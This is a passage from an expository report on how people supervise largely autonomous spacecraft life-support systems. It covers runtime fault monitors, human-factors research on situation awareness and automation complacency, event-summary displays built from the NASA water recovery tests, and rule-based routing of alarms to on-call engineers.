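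Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger explain in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* that integrating a monitor closely with the flight software gives it access to internal variables but risks disturbing the program it checks. Reading the data that passes between computers is safer, but the monitor then misses any fault that never shows up in that data.

### What the checks cannot catch

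A faulty sensor can cause the software to miss a conflict. Suppose tasks A and B are both using the pump, but the sensor shows the pump as off. The contract's assumption then evaluates to false, so the verdict is "inactive" and the conflict goes unreported. The designers would need another check on the sensor, or a rule that treats an unexpected "inactive" as a warning.

Sensor data can also be out of date. In guidance on software hazards across its programmes, NASA (2026) reported that timing faults and stale or invalid data recur. A monitor using an old reading may return a verdict that fits earlier conditions rather than current ones. NASA's suggestions include stronger data validity checks and more than one source for time stamps.

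Most flight software compares only current values with fixed limits, and Dabney and colleagues write that this often causes trouble in operation. During a SpaceX launch in November 2020, three working propellant heaters appeared to be out of range because engineers had set the limit too cautiously. A check on current values can also miss a slow decline until it crosses the limit. Checks on a series of readings can detect trends and are less sensitive to noise. Some monitors also extrapolate the trend to see whether it leads to trouble. Searching every possible future from the present state would be more thorough, but Dabney and colleagues consider it impractical because there are too many states to compute.

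Like the checks built into 3T, all these methods can check only for conditions that somebody has thought of. They can still catch a problem with an unexpected cause. For example, a limit on how long the post-processor may reject water would have flagged the growing interruptions, whatever was causing them. But even a correct warning does not determine what to do next.

### Fault management for deep-space habitats in 2025 and 2026

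Recent work, mostly in simulation, tries to widen the range of faults that software can detect. HabSim, a simulator of a lunar habitat, lets researchers introduce meteorite impacts, moonquakes, fires and component failures. *HabSim* (2025) uses it to follow a fire as it spreads and simulated systems detect it and repair the damage. Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, in *HabSim-HMS*, add a health management system with fault detectors in each part of the habitat, a program that combines their results, and a link to Earth with realistic delays. They prefer this layered design because the number of possible links between faults and effects grows too fast for a single central program to handle. But their simulated life support controls only temperature and pressure, so it could not reproduce most of the failures in the water test.

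*Unsupervised Fault Detection in Sensor Networks for Extraterrestrial Habitats* uses HabSim and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, to look for faulty temperature and pressure sensors. Readings that the network reproduces badly are suspect. Engineers don't have to label examples of each fault beforehand, which helps when they can't predict the next fault. But an unusual reading may be an accurate measurement of an unusual event, such as a fire.

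The Gateway engineers have used R2U2 to check plans before a spacecraft carries them out. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) simulate a timeline of tasks many times, randomly varying start times, durations, resource use and command failures. R2U2 checks each run against automatically generated contracts. A realistic timeline produces thousands of verdicts per run, so the team built tools that pick out the failures and trace each one to the task behind it. The engineers choose the range of variation and can add rare cases by hand. The simulation can therefore reveal bad combinations of events they foresaw, but it can't show the effects of events they didn't include.

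In March 2026, the month NASA paused Gateway, Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues (2026) presented *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* at a workshop. The paper describes a response to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth. The schedule left little room to change the flight software, so the team supplied new data to the manager's planner, which combined simple existing behaviours into a more complex response. The water team had been able to rewrite procedures while the equipment was running. Flight software is harder to change, so a response that depends on new data instead of new code could be useful when something the designers missed comes up during a mission.

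None of these systems has yet had a trial like the water test, which ran real life-support hardware for months. For orbital missions, *Space AI* (2025) recommends that onboard software handle frequent, well-understood faults and pass ambiguous ones to operators on the ground. Near Mars, urgent ambiguous faults would have to go to the crew, who might not have looked at the system for hours.

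## How supervisors lose track of an automated system

An astronaut who answers an alarm after hours away has to work out what the equipment has been doing before she can decide how to respond. The most widely used definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving, understanding and projecting. In the water test, an engineer who saw that the post-processor was in standby had perceived its state. An engineer who knew it was in standby because the reverse-osmosis unit upstream had stopped had also understood it. Projecting would have meant realizing that the evaporator would also go into standby once its brine ran out.

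A person can reach one level of situation awareness and miss the next. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Endsley lists the crash as a possible mode error, in which the crew may have set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Both settings use the same digits, so a pilot who had the wrong mode in mind could have read them correctly and still misunderstood them.

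As this case suggests, a supervisor has to keep track of both the machinery and the software that runs it. If pressure is falling in a tank, she needs to know whether the control software has detected the drop, whether it is already responding, and whether a command from her would interfere with that response.

### Why watching teaches less than doing

The simplest reason supervisors lose track of an automated system is that they are attending to something else. Sim, Cummings and Smith (2008) note in *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions* that supervisors typically divide their attention among many tasks.

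But people can lose awareness even while they are watching. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions, and varied how much control the person kept. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower awareness, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because people had gone from processing information actively to processing it passively. Someone who chooses an action has to work out why it is needed, and remembers it better than someone who sees it on a screen.

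An experiment with professionals supports the same conclusion. Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, had twelve pilots track a target, monitor instruments and operate weapons in a flight simulator. Only the weapons task was ever automated. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target but left the rest to the pilot. Under full automation, it also fired the weapon. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, although full automation left them less to do.

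Automation can also remove feedback. A controller that speeds up a pump to compensate for a leak keeps the water level normal, so a supervisor who checks the level doesn't see the leak. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study how people work with automation in nuclear control rooms, count Air Transat Flight 236 among the aviation cases in which an active automatic system hid the failure of a component. The better a controller compensates, the later the fault appears in the readings it holds steady. By then the fault may be close to the limit of what the controller can correct.

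### Complacency about reliable automation

*Complacency* means checking automation less carefully than its actual reliability justifies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Participants detected an automated system's failures very efficiently when monitoring it was their only task, however reliable it was. They detected failures less well when they also had other tasks and the automation was consistently reliable.

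A follow-up experiment tested whether people missed failures because the automated task was at the edge of the screen. Twelve people each completed four half-hour sessions over two days, with the automated task moved to the centre. The automation was 87.5 per cent reliable throughout for six of them, while its reliability alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent for the other six. Those whose automation had constant reliability monitored it poorly and the others did not, so moving the task had not solved the problem. The groups were small, but the result matched the earlier one.

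Nobody would make an oxygen generator less dependable to keep the crew alert. Some reduction in checking is sensible, because an astronaut with an experiment to run should spend less time on a machine that rarely fails than on one that often does. Checking less becomes complacency when she checks too rarely given the harm a missed fault could do. How often is enough is hard to judge for a fault that has never happened.

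### What a few checks a day leave out

The people in these experiments sat in front of the equipment's displays. A supervisor who checks in from elsewhere also misses the equipment's sounds and smells. But sounds can mislead people who hear them. Schreckenghost and colleagues noted that when software turns on a fan, the background noise the crew hears changes. Someone who doesn't know about the command could mistake the new noise for a fault.

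Occasional checks also make it harder to learn what is normal. Schreckenghost and colleagues argued that supervisors benefit from seeing even "typical" performance because they need to know it when they respond to an anomaly. In the water test, for example, the evaporator's heaters normally took five minutes to warm up. A newcomer who had not watched many starts might shut down a healthy machine after four. Normal values also shift as membranes wear and crews change the settings, so knowledge from training on Earth goes out of date.

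Supervisors can also miss what happens between checks. A pump that stops and restarts three times between breakfast and lunch can look healthy at both checks. A colleague may also have intervened manually in that time. Members of the water team told each other about manual interventions by phone and email, so anyone who missed the message could find a valve in an unexpected position and blame the software.

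### Testing awareness and asking people to rate it

Researchers must measure awareness before they can say that automation reduces it. The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions such as "Is the outlet valve open?" or "Which tank will fill first?" The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. The questions can cover all three levels of awareness.

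SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to judge their own awareness, usually after the task. They rate the demand that the situation made on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and how well they understood the situation. The short version combines the three ratings:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

An operator working by hand might rate her understanding at 5, the demand at 6 and her supply of attention at 4, for a score of 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. With automation the work feels easier, so she might rate the demand at 3, which raises her score to 6 even though she understands no more than before. Her results on the freeze test would not improve. People also cannot report what they do not know they have missed, so an operator who overlooked a leak may sincerely rate her understanding as excellent.

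Freeze tests interrupt the work and measure only what a person can recall with the displays blanked. An experienced operator may not remember a pressure reading because she knows where to find it. If an astronaut has just woken up, a freeze test would mostly measure what she missed while asleep, so asking the questions after she has had a few minutes at the display would be more useful.

### More automation, harder falls

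Researchers often divide a task into four stages that software can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the water test, the software that cleared clogged tubes did all four. It read the pressures, ranked the tubes, chose one and changed its airflow. A less automated version might have ranked the tubes and left the choice to an engineer. The *degree of automation* rises as software covers later stages or works more independently within a stage.

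*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes an expected trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, several of them published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

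| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the trade-off, but the evidence on awareness is mixed. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, showed no trend in four and rose in two. Endsley and Kiris's experiment gave one of the clearest results, −0.84 for both awareness and performance after failure. The method was coarse in treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment that missed a real effect counted as showing none.

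The most important finding for design concerns the step from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this step, the correlation with performance after failure was −0.90. The meta-analysis therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after failure. Both came from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, and one was *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Manzey and Onnasch also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The step may well be important, but the correlation is much less secure than it would be if all six experiments had measured performance after failure.

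Ranking systems from less to more automated can also hide the effect of automating a particular part of the job. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, tested 30 people on a dynamic control task. They recovered worse from automation failures when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. But the meta-analysis gives this experiment a correlation of only +0.03 between level of automation and performance after failure, because recovery did not worsen steadily from one level to the next. Awareness tended to rise with automation (+0.60), possibly because people with less to do have more time to look around. Unlike a crew member, the participants had no second task to take up that time.

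*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, by Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok, describes the one experiment of the 18 that came close to spaceflight. People operated a simulated robotic arm in routine and abnormal scenarios. The experiment produced the strongest loss of awareness in the meta-analysis, a correlation of −1, and the largest benefit in routine work. NASA teaches its engineers about this trade-off in training slides, and also teaches that making the automation's workings visible can reduce the harm. Sim and colleagues report that Shuttle pilots believed the Shuttle's automatic landing system would reduce their awareness. Nobody found out whether they were right, because NASA considered the system too risky to test in flight.

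### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Most of this evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. These four experiments showed little sign of the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the trade-off might hold for simple work but doubted that it could guide the design of a complex plant.

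In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator. A computerized system gave them four degrees of help, from none to extensive. The crews' awareness rose with automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

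Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the automated procedure system kept working, and software that helps a crew manage a stuck valve might be expected to help more when it does more. The experiment had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference, and it did not measure routine performance, so it covered only half of the trade-off.

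Wickens and colleagues objected most sharply to the awareness questionnaire, which asked operators to say which plant readings were important. They argued that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the questionnaire in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), which presents this and three related studies. They argued that its scores had differed between scenarios and that it had worked well in another experiment.

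The same operators rated their own out-of-the-loop problems as worse when automation increased, even though their questionnaire scores improved. The improvement on the questionnaire only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), while the worsening in the self-ratings was much clearer (p below 0.01). Jamieson and Skraaning gave the self-ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more because they addressed the question most directly. The operators may have noticed a difficulty that did not lead to errors because the scenarios were too short or too easy.

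Another study in the presentation is closer to unattended life support. In 2009, software took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers looked for out-of-the-loop episodes using awareness scores, task performance, video, interviews and a button that a plant expert pressed whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable episodes among 144 observations. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But these operators were in the control room throughout and had no other tasks.

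The presentation also questions whether anyone can rank real plants by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six scenarios from a 1998 experiment by how many controllers, protections and automatic programs were active, and for how long. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. A life support system would pose the same difficulty, since each machine has its own controllers and a sequencer or planner may sit above them.

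For life support, the objection about the stuck valve helps separate equipment failures from software failures. In the water test, pumps failed while the control software was working, and on other nights the software crashed while the pumps were sound. The nuclear results suggest that trained crews can handle equipment failures well with a lot of automated help, but they provide little evidence about how crews manage when the software fails and that help disappears.

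The debate has since shifted to what counts as a failure. In a rejoinder to fifteen commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson noted that none defended the usual laboratory failure, a sudden and unexplained loss of the automation, as representative of real work. One commentary reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that used what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, such as bad sensor data misleading a working controller. The corrupted packet that brought down the water system's message server would be a systemic failure. Newer experiments have not settled the question of awareness. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (2025) returned to automated procedures in a simulated nuclear plant and gave participants a second task, but focused on workload and trust.

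### From minutes at a screen to hours away

Some of the laboratory results apply better than others to intermittent monitoring. The finding about passive watching probably applies, perhaps even more strongly, because a crew member who sees only the results of the software's decisions is more passive than a student who watches it make them. Fatigue from staring at a screen should matter less, because someone who checks the display for five minutes comes to it fresh. They may also notice a change that a person watching all day would have got used to.

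Astronauts who are not watching a display would show complacency by postponing checks, shortening them or accepting a summary without opening the details. The pressure to do so could be greater than in the laboratory, because the automation in the complacency experiments got one event in eight wrong, while the water hardware halted only once every week or two. Experiments also tend to scatter failures at random. Shayne Loft, in a commentary that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, wrote that people in aviation and defence learn from the context when their automation is likely to need help. A crew living with one life support system for two years could learn this too if they see enough of its behaviour.

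The nuclear crews had training and discipline like an astronaut's, but they never left the room. The engineers in the water test left the system unattended between checks, and three or four checks a day were enough to supervise it for a year. However, they had built the software, and nobody tested what they knew about the system's state at any given moment. None of these studies measured how long a trained person needs to regain awareness of a system's state after hours of other work.

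Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote that a supervisor must be able to "maintain or rapidly reacquire" awareness. For someone who looks in a few times a day, reacquiring it is the more realistic aim. How quickly she must do so depends on the time to effect. Suppose a leak becomes dangerous in 30 minutes. If it takes 2 minutes for the alert to bring her to the display and 15 minutes to close off the damaged section, she has 13 minutes to work out what is happening. If water quality is declining over weeks, she can spend a day reading the history and still act in time.

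## Displays for someone who looks in a few times a day

From January 2004 to January 2005, on-call engineers at Johnson supervised a water purifier like the water test's post-processor while doing other jobs. One morning the system shut down at 5:41 because its feed tank was empty, and restarted at 7:04. An engineer who opened a schematic of the equipment at 8:00 would have seen it running normally. In *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson describe this episode and the displays they built to explain events that no longer show in the system's current state.

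A live schematic is enough for someone at a console, who sees each change as it happens, but someone who looks in a few times a day sees only the current state. In earlier tests, engineers who saw a problem on the schematic opened tables of logged readings, and went to the hardware if the tables did not explain it. Someone who looks in when the schematic appears normal has no reason to open the tables and may miss earlier changes.

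The tables are also slow to read. One row from the reverse-osmosis unit's log in May 2001 starts with the date and time, followed by 15121, 12470, 247 and 0. At one row every five minutes, each unit's log grows by 72 rows in a six-hour gap between checks. The water system has about 200 sensors and actuators, so that could mean some 14,000 numbers. Fitzgerald, Firby and colleagues (2004) argue in *Complex Event Pattern Recognition for Long-Term System Monitoring* that the current state may tell a supervisor too little, while a detailed log can overwhelm her.

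### What a catch-up display has to hold

Bonasso and colleagues found it time-consuming to detect problems from schematics and logs, especially changes too gradual to notice without a history. They wanted displays that combined equipment readings with information from the upper tiers of the control software, where the procedures and plans are. Their experience and later NASA work point to five kinds of content:

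| Content | Example from the water equipment | What a live schematic shows |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, with intended and actual effects | The software opened a valve to raise the flow, and the flow rose | An open valve and a flow reading |
| Named operating modes | The reverse-osmosis unit is purging brine | Valve positions and pump speeds |
| Trends | Water quality falls towards the end of each cleaning interval | The latest quality reading |
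| Past anomalies and how software or people handled them | The purifier ran out of feed water and restarted 83 minutes later | A purifier running normally |
| What is planned next | The next membrane cleaning is due in 18 hours | Nothing |

Intended effects matter because a display that lists only commands would hide a valve that opened without raising the flow.

A supervisor can tell from the name of the mode which readings to expect. During membrane cleaning, for example, the reverse-osmosis unit's recirculation pump runs backwards at a third of its normal speed, which would be a sign of trouble in any other mode. *Situation views* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 2003) describes software that reminds the supervisor how it defines each event and what values to expect, so she does not have to remember them from training.

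### Why the history belongs in the interface

Someone has to decide which program keeps this history. Fitzgerald and colleagues trace part of the problem to a common interface design in which the screen more or less directly reflects a model of the system's current state. Control software can often work from such a model. To turn a valve, for example, it needs the valve's current position, not its earlier ones. Even after a power cut, the water system's sequencer needed only its latest saved state to restart.

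The supervisor needs a different model, one that covers the hours since her last check and includes manual repairs and other events from outside the control program. The Johnson team therefore put event recognition and event history in separate software between the controller and the screen.

This separation also makes the display safer to change. During the 2004-05 test, engineers kept rewriting event definitions as users changed their minds about what they wanted to see. A mistake in a definition could produce a misleading summary but not send a wrong command to a pump. In the water test, engineers could also add information to the main display without affecting the control code.

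The drawback is that engineers must maintain two descriptions of the equipment, one in the controller and one in the interface. If they change a shutdown procedure without updating the matching event definition, the display may describe the new shutdown wrongly or fail to show it.

### How software turns readings into events

The Complex Event Recognition Architecture (CERA), developed at the company I/NET, builds summaries from simple events. A simple event is a condition on the data, such as a lamp's relay reading zero, which means that the lamp is off. Experts on the equipment then combine events into patterns:

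| Pattern | When it is complete |
|---|---|
| One | A particular event occurs |
| One-of | Any event on a list occurs |
| In-order | Every event on a list occurs in the given order, whatever happens in between |
| All | Every event on a list occurs, in any order |
| Within | An event starts and finishes within a set length of time |

A completed pattern counts as an event itself, so it can form part of a larger pattern. Fitzgerald and colleagues demonstrated this nesting by replaying logs from the water test, including a night when the sequencer lost contact with the equipment:

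1. At 04:02, CERA received a message that contact had failed. The message included how long contact had been missing, so CERA dated the loss to 03:56.
2. An "all" pattern waited for the four water units to enter their safe states. The reverse-osmosis unit and the evaporator did so at 04:04, the biological processor at 04:05 and the post-processor at 04:09. CERA then reported a loss of contact followed by a complete shutdown.
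3. A larger "in-order" pattern waited for all four units to restart. The evaporator started at 14:32 but stopped again at 14:48, which cancelled its part of the pattern. It restarted at 14:52, by which time the other three were running, and the pattern was complete.

The supervisor could then read a single entry, a loss of contact and recovery lasting from 03:56 to 14:52. Without the cancellation rule, CERA would have reported a full recovery while the evaporator was stopped. An unfinished pattern is also useful, because if two units have shut down after a loss of contact, the supervisor can expect the others to follow.

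CERA processed two days of logged events in under four seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, so speed was not an obstacle. Writing the patterns is the slow part, and it requires people who know the equipment.

### The purifier shutdown of 17 November 2004

The Situation Viewer, a display in the 2004-05 test, let engineers open a CERA summary level by level. Schreckenghost and colleagues used it to examine a purifier shutdown on the afternoon of 17 November 2004. The top level showed three steps: air and water flow stopped at 15:07, the ultraviolet lamps were off at 15:08, and either the incoming air flow or the incoming water pressure dropped.

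When the engineer opened the first step, she saw the evidence for it, a change from on to off in the relay for the oxygen concentrator's feed pump. The second step opened to show three relay readings, one for each lamp. For the third step, the viewer printed the pressure drop in black because CERA had observed it. It printed events that CERA had not observed in grey, to remind the engineer how else a shutdown could unfold and help her compare this one with others.

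At the bottom, the engineer could see the readings as a plot, a table or a set of minimum, maximum and average values. In the example, the event list gives 15:08 for the low pressure, but Schreckenghost and colleagues write that the plot shows pressure falling below its limit at 15:00 and air flow falling below its limit about seven minutes later.

One of the times may be a misprint, or CERA may ignore an event in an "in-order" pattern until the steps before it are complete. In that case, if the pressure was already low at 15:00, CERA would not have counted it until the lamps were off at 15:08.

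The difference affects the diagnosis because, in the water test, low pressure at the inlet made the post-processor switch off its oxygen concentrator and lamps. A pressure drop at 15:00 could have caused the shutdown, but one at 15:08 looks like a result of it. An engineer who read only the top level would see the pressure drop listed last and might not look upstream for a lost water supply.

### Cleanings that the log missed

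Recognizing events also depends on how often the software records data. In the water test, the five-minute log missed many of the membrane cleanings. Even if every cleaning had lasted the full four minutes, about one in five would have fallen entirely between two entries.

The control team added a detector to the unit's display software to flag cleanings in the log. It checked readings taken every 15 seconds, or about 16 during a four-minute cleaning, and identified a cleaning when the recirculation pump ran slowly in reverse. The flags saved the unit's engineer from searching days of sequencer records to see how cleaning affected water quality.

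The detector could keep the log small without losing the event because the engineers knew what a cleaning looked like in the data. For brief events that nobody has described, a display could store the highest and lowest value in each five-minute period, which would at least show that something had happened.

### Experiments with displays for spacecraft supervisors

The evidence for catch-up displays comes mainly from the experience of engineers who built and used them. After a year, the engineers in the 2004-05 test relied on the new software, but nobody compared them with a group that had only schematics and logs. Near the end of the water test, engineers put the sequencer's record of its procedures online so that they could investigate problems remotely. That trial lasted two weeks, and no important anomaly occurred for them to investigate.

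Buchner's doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado Boulder, *Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* (2025), compares other displays in controlled experiments. In one experiment, 33 people from the campus watched a simulated satellite approach and inspect a dead one. Each person used one of three displays: text and flat graphs like those in today's control rooms, a three-dimensional view on an ordinary screen, or a similar view in a virtual-reality headset. They each completed seven trials of about eight minutes and could not intervene.

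People with either three-dimensional view answered more questions correctly about what the situation meant and what would happen next. But those wearing headsets, in which the battery and fuel levels moved with the satellite, more often failed to report changes in those levels on time. The three displays did not differ significantly for information that stayed in a fixed place. A life support display should therefore keep the readings people check most often in the same position.

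In another experiment, 45 people could act as well as watch. They chose when to fire the satellite's thrusters, and could switch on a light to improve tracking or abandon the mission. Awareness did not differ significantly between displays, but in the hardest scenarios the median score, on a scale from 2 to 13, was 6 for people with flat graphs and 8 for people with either three-dimensional view.

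The same people returned up to eight days later, and this time everyone used the flat graphs. Those who had trained in virtual reality answered 90 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent for those who had trained on flat graphs. In the hardest scenarios, though, the virtual-reality group scored lower on their decisions than people who had trained with the three-dimensional view on a screen.

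Buchner also studied how twelve participants checked an automated system's judgements about whether satellite images showed troops. Three panels held the evidence: an ordinary image on the left, a thermal image, and a record of whether all the data had arrived. When only one panel contradicted the system, participants caught the error most often if that panel was the ordinary image, which they also looked at longest. Buchner never changed the layout, so the reason could be the panel's position or its familiar content. Participants reviewed 94 per cent of the judgements but were right only 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the system alone.

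This last result matters for a display like the Situation Viewer because it suggests that people can miss a contradiction even with the evidence in front of them. The benefit of three-dimensional views is harder to apply to life support, because orbits are difficult to picture from flat graphs, whereas a supervisor of water equipment usually needs to know what happened first. Buchner's participants also stayed at the display throughout each short trial. A more direct test would be to have trained people leave for several hours, then compare how quickly they understand a fault from a schematic and from an event summary.

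### Adding the plan to the history

A returning supervisor also needs the plan to judge whether the equipment is in the state it should be in. Astronauts on the International Space Station see their schedule in one program and their procedures in another. Karasinski, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Mission Timelines and Procedures to Enhance Situational Awareness*, report that the only connection between the two is that each scheduled activity's description links to its procedure.

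A prototype brought schedules, procedures and equipment data together in Playbook, a NASA planning tool. Progress through a procedure could show whether an activity was running late and which later activities it might delay. Equipment data could often confirm that a step was complete without the astronaut having to report it. For life support, such a display could show that a filter change is half finished and that the purifier must stay off until the change is finished.

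Nine people tried the prototype in remote sessions of about 45 minutes. Some had experience of station operations and others had none. They played a flight controller following an astronaut's maintenance task and talked through what they were thinking. All of them found the added graphs and indicators helpful, but they interpreted the new features inconsistently.

The word "on" is ambiguous for a hatch, so the label should be "open" or "closed". Green can also mislead if it marks a closed hatch when the task requires an open one. Karasinski and colleagues recommend showing the expected state beside the current one and using colour to indicate whether the equipment is in the state the task requires. Their study was good at exposing confusing labels, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show that the combined display improved awareness.

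### What a summary can hide

Event summaries, like the control software's own checks, cover only what their designers foresaw. If a purifier shuts down in a way that no pattern describes, CERA produces no summary of it. The Johnson team had to adjust definitions and fix errors in the detection software throughout the 2004-05 test.

A correct summary can be more misleading than no summary at all. "Shut down and restarted normally" may be true every day while the shutdowns grow longer. In the water test, the post-processor's interruptions lengthened as wicks and membranes upstream wore out. Showing how often an event has occurred and how long it lasted each time would make the change visible.

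Access to raw data partly solves the problem if the supervisor opens the data and they go back far enough. In the loss-of-contact example, CERA began saving readings for its summary only when it detected the loss at 04:02, six minutes after contact had failed. Evidence of the cause might be in earlier readings, so the display should also link to the ordinary logs. The display could also list large changes that no pattern explains, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as large.

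The logs can fail too. In the water test, the message server crashed and stopped the logging programs. A catch-up display should mark any period without data, because a supervisor could otherwise mistake a gap in the record for a period when nothing happened.

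## Telling the right person at the right time

A catch-up display helps only after somebody opens it, and some faults will not wait that long. Suppose an engineer checks the equipment every T hours, and a fault does its harm t hours after it starts. If the fault starts x hours after a check, the next check is T − x hours away. That is too late if T − x is more than t, which means that x is less than T − t. For a fault that is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance of finding it too late is therefore

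(T − t) / T = 1 − t/T

when t is less than T, and zero otherwise.

In the water test, the engineer on duty checked the system every six hours, and Bonasso and colleagues report that the microbes could live for five or six hours without feed. If they survive for five hours and the feed is equally likely to stop at any time between checks, the chance that the engineer finds the problem too late is 1 − 5/6, or one in six.

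Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the engineer recognizes the fault immediately and repairs it in no time. If the repair takes an hour, the engineer has to find the fault an hour sooner:

| Time until the fault does its harm | Found too late, instant repair | Found too late, one-hour repair |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 100% |
| 3 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 5 hours | 17% | 33% |
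| 7 hours | 0% | 0% |

More frequent checks help with the slower faults. Schreckenghost and colleagues put the interval between checks in earlier tests at three to four hours, which would have been short enough to save the microbes. But *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues, 2004) explains that engineers out of the office tried to check every four hours during the day and were on call overnight in case somebody else noticed a problem. A leak that becomes dangerous in half an hour would need a check at least every half hour, day and night, and the crew would be back to something close to vigilant monitoring.

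### Rules that match events to people

The software can instead send a *notice*, a message to a person about an event. In the water test, the displays sounded an alarm when they lost their data connection, but only an engineer with a display running could hear it. Johnson's Distributed Collaboration and Interaction project, or DCI, was meant to reach engineers wherever they were.

DCI gave each engineer a liaison agent, a program that worked on that engineer's behalf. The agent tracked its user's role, location, schedule and login status. Every agent received every event the detection software reported, then used rules to decide which ones its user should hear about.

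Each rule has a condition and a directive. The condition compares a property of the event or user with a value, and can join several such comparisons with "and" or "or". One example matches any event in the category "communications". Categories are nested within broader ones, so a rule for all life support events would also match a communications failure.

When the condition matches, the directive settles how to present the notice:

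| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Delay | Immediately; when the person is available; stored for viewing at any time |
| Emphasis | Draws the person's full attention; noticeable without distracting; none |
| Medium | On screen now; on screen at the next login; email; pager |

How the agent delivers a message can depend on whether the person is logged in. One published directive requires immediate delivery with full emphasis: the agent shows the message on screen if the user is logged in, and otherwise pages them and keeps a copy to show at the next login.

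When several rules match the same event, the agent uses the most urgent delay, the strongest emphasis and every medium listed among them. For example, if one rule specifies an immediate email with no emphasis and another specifies a full-emphasis page when the person is available, the agent sends a full-emphasis notice immediately by both email and pager, a combination neither rule specifies. An extra rule can therefore make a notice more intrusive but never less. This is a safe way to resolve conflicts, but as rules accumulate over the years, they would tend to interrupt people more.

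The organization in charge of the team, which for astronauts would be NASA's crew office, writes the rules. Users can add their own preferences, but these cannot override the organization's rules. For example, an engineer could ask for an email each time the purifier finished a tank of water, but could not switch off the page for a control failure. When people change roles, their agents load the rules for the new role, so nobody has to remember to redirect the alarms.

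### One alarm, from the laboratory to the engineer

Three engineers shared the work in the 2004-05 notice test. The Prime handled any problem the automation could not, and the Backup took over if the Prime was unavailable. Different engineers took these two roles each week, while the Coordinator, who knew the control software best, stayed the same throughout.

The most critical anomaly that DCI detected was a loss of communication within the control system. It suspended the control software until somebody reset it. Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, in *Helping Humans*, describe how an earlier prototype handled such an alarm, and the test used much the same sequence:

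1. The detection software recognizes the failure and sends an event to all the agents.
2. The Prime's agent finds a matching rule. If he is online, the notice icon on his screen changes and the computer beeps. If he is offline, the agent pages him.
3. The Backup's agent records the same event without drawing her attention to it, so she can carry on with her work.
4. A planning program puts the repair on the Prime's schedule, and his agent asks him to confirm that he will do it.
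5. If he does not confirm within a set time, the planner gives the repair to the Backup and notifies them both.

The confirmation matters because a notice may go unread. DCI required confirmation only for urgent tasks. For routine tasks, an agent inferred progress from weaker evidence, such as the user's arrival at the task's location.

An agent can also be wrong about where its user is. DCI counted people as online until they logged out or their session timed out, so an engineer who went to lunch without logging out could get an urgent notice on a screen nobody was watching. The time limit in step 5 protects against this mistake, although the Backup starts late. During the test, the team also began sending critical notices by several media at once, because they could not be sure which one an offline engineer would see.

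### A year of notices

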